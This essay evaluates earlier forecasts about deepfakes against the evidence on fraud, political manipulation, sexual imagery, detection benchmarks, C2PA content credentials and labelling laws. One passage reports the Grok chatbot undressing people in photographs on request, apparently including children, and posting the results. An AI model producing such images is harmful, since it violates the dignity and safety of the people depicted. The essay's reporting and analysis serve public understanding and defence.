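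The small figure is reassuring about hidden nudges, but the large one shows that AI can be very persuasive without fake video if people will sit through the argument. A campaign would first have to get voters into that conversation, and changing someone's view on one economic policy is probably easier than changing their vote.

People use fakes for political manipulation, so the first half of claim 4 holds. Lee's stronger warning, that AI would dwarf earlier election interference, has little support so far if he meant its effect on votes.

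### Fraud

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the CFO and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about US$25 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

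Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage. If so, they needed a meeting in which the victim mostly listened, but not the live face swaps that are now possible. In *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes*, Daukantas quotes Dinusha Frings, the head of a European biometrics association, who says more generally that a deepfake need not be "particularly advanced or believable" to work.

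The overall cost of such fraud is much harder to estimate. The FBI's total for reported internet crime in 2024 was $16.6 billion, but that figure covers everything from investment scams to ransomware. About $2.8 billion of it came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. The Arup theft was this kind of fraud, but so were thousands of cases that involved only a forged email. The 2024 statistics sorted losses by type of scheme and had no separate total for deepfakes. Victims often can't report whether a deepfake was used, because someone who sent money after a phone call may never learn whether the voice was synthetic. The US Treasury's financial crime unit has warned banks about fraud that uses generative AI, which suggests a real problem but doesn't measure its size.

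Lee's claim that forgers could fake anything digital covers the technique used against Arup. He didn't predict this kind of fraud, though, and it has caused some of the most easily measured losses.

### Sexual images

GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative journalists, says that the "overwhelming majority" of deepfake traffic consists of sexualised images meant to humiliate individual women. In 2019, before Lee wrote, the security company Deeptrace had already found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 percent as pornography. Nearly all the victims it identified were women, many of them actresses and singers.

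More people can now become victims. Making one of those videos took some skill and many pictures of the target, which made celebrities the easiest targets. "Nudify" apps now need only one ordinary photograph, so a schoolchild can make fake nude images of a classmate.

In early 2026, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot built into the site, would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear or underwear, and the group did not establish who had consented, so it isn't a count of victims. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations,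 and X restricted the feature.

Legislators have acted faster on intimate deepfakes than on political ones. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A British law that came into force in early 2026 goes further and bans creating intimate deepfakes, even if nobody publishes them.

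Lee seriously misjudged where the harm would fall by treating pornography as background, given that it already made up nearly all known deepfake videos. The chapter apparently mentioned celebrity pornography, and the blackmail in the story is related, but Lee's forecasts and his warnings in the interview and foreword concentrate on politics and public information. In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were using a tactic similar to the story's blackmail, turning people's social media photos into explicit images and demanding money. This supports the blackmail half of claim 4.

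### Denying real recordings

Deepfakes also make it easier for people to deny that real recordings are genuine, which legal scholars call the liar's dividend. A possible example comes from the Nigerian campaign. According to allAfrica, Akintunde Babatunde, who runs a journalism centre in Abuja, told Deutsche Welle about a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. De Nadal and Jančárik describe the reverse, in which politicians share a deepfake and claim to believe it. Harabin and Marček may have done this in Slovakia, but it is almost impossible to prove what somebody believed.

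In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults text or video reports of real political scandals, followed for some participants by the politician's denial. The denials raised support for the politician when the report was written, even among supporters of the other party, but made little or no difference when it was on video.

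These results are reassuring about video evidence, but the experiments took place before anyone could generate a realistic clip from a written description. People trusted video partly because it was hard to fake. In the recent study mentioned earlier, listeners were more likely than those in 2021 to mistake genuine speech for fake. Denials of audio and video may therefore work better now, but someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

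Courts have already faced both problems. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers refused to confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about its driving software, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge objected that this would let any famous person avoid responsibility for their own words. In September 2025, a California judge dismissed a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. Lee had called forged courtroom evidence "a likely path" four years earlier. The deepfake was poor, with a monotone voice and expressions that repeated every few seconds, and the judge spotted it herself.

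## Can fakes be detected, or real recordings proved genuine?

Software can detect many deepfakes, but it often fails on fakes from generators it wasn't trained on. Lee was right that computers would struggle to detect fakes, although computing power seems to matter less than he thought. His long-term solution, authenticating recordings as they are made, already exists in some cameras and phones, but uploading the files often removes the proof.

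### How detectors learn, and why they fail

Most detectors are neural networks that train on thousands of files labelled as real or fake. For each file, the network estimates the probability $p$ that it is fake, and training adjusts the network to reduce a score called the log loss:

$$L = -\left[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real file. If the file is a fake, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes add a large loss.

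The formula doesn't specify what to look for, so the network may learn to spot the seam where a swapped face meets the neck, or pixel patterns too faint for people to see. It may also learn something irrelevant. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a test with millions of images from eight generators. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to irrelevant cues like these.

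Detectors can miss fakes from a new generator because it leaves different traces. For instance, a video made entirely from a text prompt has no seam around the face, so a detector that relies on seams will probably classify it as real.

The best-known early test was Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020. Its dataset had more than 100,000 face-swap videos of 3,426 actors, according to *SoK* (2024), and *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021) reports that 2,114 teams took part. The organisers scored entries by log loss on 10,000 hidden videos. Their paper, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), reports that 60 percent of the entries scored 0.69 or better. The other 40 percent did worse than if they had given every video a 50 percent chance of being fake, which would have scored 0.69. Facebook put the winner's accuracy at about 65 percent.

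*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) showed, using about half of the hidden videos, that the winning models also made larger errors on people with darker skin. That would be a serious defect in software meant to protect Nigerian politicians.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of X and TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real file. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

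Open-source detectors that had been nearly perfect on older tests did little better than guessing. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a detector that falls from 1 to 0.5 has lost all its ability to tell real from fake. AASIST, an audio detector, fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Scores fell by an average of 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The paper gives 50 percent for video, but the scores it lists for three video detectors work out to an average fall of about 41 percent.

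Commercial detectors did better, with the best ones correctly classifying 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio clips. The audio figure is probably too high, because labellers who couldn't trace a clip to its source marked it as fake only if at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

The newest benchmark, from September 2026, uses videos of one person speaking, the kind that Amaka's clients might have ordered. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected 271 real clips and made 2,420 fakes with seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. They tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. One of them, DFD-FCG, had an AUC of 0.943 on a 2025 set of face swaps and talking faces but 0.498, about chance, on the new clips. The detector that did best on the new clips scored 0.697, down from 0.899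 on the 2025 set. Some detectors did much worse than chance on particular generators, usually rating the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

People caught only 52.6 percent of these fakes, but they and the software sometimes failed on different types of clip. People recognised just 25 percent of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, had animated from a still image, while three detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on the same type of clip, so detectors can still help where people do badly.

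### Computing power or data?

Both recent benchmarks include an experiment that points to training data as the main problem. Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60 percent of their collection and tested them on the rest. Average AUC rose by 58 percent for video and 81 percent for audio, but only 4.5 percent for images. The best retrained video detector reached 75 percent accuracy, close to the best commercial one. The researchers suggest that commercial detectors perform better mainly because companies train them on better data.

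Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on just 71 fakes of official statements, all from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. The detector's AUC on Veo 3.1 rose from 0.766 to 0.956, although it had trained on no Veo clips. When they used fakes from Wan 2.2 instead, the average AUC across all generators barely changed, and with LTX 2.3 it fell. Retraining on new fakes can therefore help a great deal, but it is hard to predict which fakes will help.

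Neither experiment varied computing power while keeping the data the same, so they don't rule out Lee's explanation. Computing power also matters indirectly, because companies need a lot of it to train a good generator, though a forger needs far less to use one. The open-source models in DF26 took between 3 and 33 minutes to make a five-second clip on one data-centre processor, which anyone can rent. A detector trained only on face swaps from 2019 would probably still miss many of those clips, even if a company spent ten times as much on training it.

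### Could scanners become like antivirus software?

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. Its detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real videos, which is better than any video detector did in Deepfake-Eval-2024. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 real videos, so only about 16 percent of its 590 alarms are right. For even half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag less than 1 percent of the real videos.

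Antivirus software partly avoids this problem by searching for exact copies of known malicious code, which harmless programs almost never contain. A website can search for copies of known deepfakes in the same way, but that doesn't detect new ones.

The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who sees only suspicious files. If half of the 10,000 videos are fake, it flags 5,000, and 95 percent of those are fake. Much of the visible use of detectors is on suspicious files. Journalists and fact-checkers began using TrueMedia.org in April 2024, and Dubawa used Hiya's detector on the Tinubu voice notes.

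AI companies have also begun to offer detectors for output from their own products, partly because new laws require it. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools at 13 companies. Seven appeared to have none. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator. Detectors are common as specialist tools but are still far from the routine protection that Lee predicted for 2041.

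### How a camera can vouch for a photograph

Authentication avoids the arms race because it doesn't depend on spotting flaws. The leading system comes from C2PA, a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in February 2021, seven months before Lee's book came out. Its records, called Content Credentials, work as follows:

1. **Capture.** The camera holds a secret key and a digital certificate, which vouches for the matching public key. On one Nikon model, for example, the photographer imports the certificate from Nikon's online service.
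2. **Hash.** Software reduces the image data to a short string of digits called a hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. **Signed manifest.** The camera writes a record, the manifest, that contains the hash and details such as the device and the time. It then uses the secret key to produce a digital signature for the manifest and attaches both to the file.
4. **Edit history.** If someone crops the photograph in compatible software, the program adds a new signed manifest that describes the change and refers to the earlier one.
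5. **Verification.** The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, and it can't reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. A photographer could sign an unaltered picture of a staged riot.

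Lee thought authentication would have to wait for much faster blockchains, but C2PA doesn't need a blockchain. The signature normally travels with the file, and anyone can check it without consulting a shared ledger. heise online's *Photo news* compares this with the padlock in a web browser, which also relies on certificates. A blockchain would make the record harder to change, but it wouldn't show whether someone had tricked the camera.

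Watermarks such as Google's SynthID usually mark a file as AI-generated rather than genuine. The generator makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound that a matching detector can recognise. A watermark carries less information than a manifest but can survive some of the ordinary copying and conversion that removes a manifest. It can also point to an online copy of the manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) counts a watermark that links to a valid manifest among the most reliable checks. But a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a file is genuine, because some generators don't add one.

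### Five years into Lee's twenty

The first consumer camera with Content Credentials, Leica's M11-P, went on sale in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone added credentials to images edited with AI, and Google's Pixel 10 added them to every photograph from its camera app. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that works with two of its professional cameras.

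Nikon added credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the fault, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users it was revoking every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this didn't fully solve the problem, because verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default.

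Verification tools still disagreed in 2026. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues checked an AI image signed by Horshack's camera. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. They also found that a photograph from an Arizona government pilot had passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence, where Lee had hoped authentication would protect recordings.

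Platforms are a bigger obstacle than cameras. Most ways of uploading a file strip out its credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

The best evidence comes from two audits in which Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In the October 2025 audit, the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33 percent. In the March 2026 audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

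Part of the trouble is that companies use different labels. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says Meta's image generator marks its output with a form of metadata that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently don't check. TikTok took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), so it may become more consistent.

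These audits covered labels on AI images. They did not test whether platforms preserve the credentials of real photographs, which matters more for Lee's remedy. He was right that replacing the world's cameras would be slow, but the first products arrived within about two years of his book, and a change in platform policy could spread their benefits much faster than new hardware could.

### What the law now requires

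Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in machine-readable form, and professional users to label any deepfakes they publish. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

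Providers have to comply before the EU has finished its common technical standards for the marks, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A voluntary code offers some guidance in the meantime. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section on marking, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

China's rules took effect earlier, in September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for these.

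Since 2 August 2026, California's law has required large providers of AI generators to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm. From January 2027, a further bill from the California Legislature will require large platforms to look for provenance data. From 2028, it will also place duties on makers of cameras and other recording devices.

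Most of these rules apply to AI-generated content, whereas Lee wanted proof of what a camera had recorded. California's rule for devices comes closest to his idea. Marking rules also work best on companies that intend to comply, because a criminal with an open-source generator on a private computer has little reason to add a mark.

### The case for credentials, and the objections

Supporters of credentials increasingly present them as a way to prove that real footage is genuine rather than to catch fakes. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, describes this change in connection with Ukraine's public broadcaster. News organisations are a promising place to start using them because they can control the camera, the editing software and the website where the footage appears.

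Viewers can usually conclude nothing from a file's lack of credentials, since almost all existing recordings lack them and an ordinary upload can remove them. But if audiences come to expect credentials, officials could dismiss genuine footage of an abuse because it has none, a new version of the liar's dividend.

Credentials can also expose the person who made the recording. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to journalists anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The file could therefore identify her, even though she never used AI.

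Protecting privacy can weaken security, however. C2PA lets a camera leave some details unsigned so that users can remove them later. The Pixel 10 Pro left location unsigned, and Golaszewski and colleagues substituted a false location that a verification tool did not detect. They argue that additional signatures would let people remove such details safely.

Lee's own version would make exclusion worse, because websites would refuse to display any recording that lacked a record made at the moment of capture. A witness in Lagos whose phone was too old to create one could film a real event and be unable to post the video on any website.
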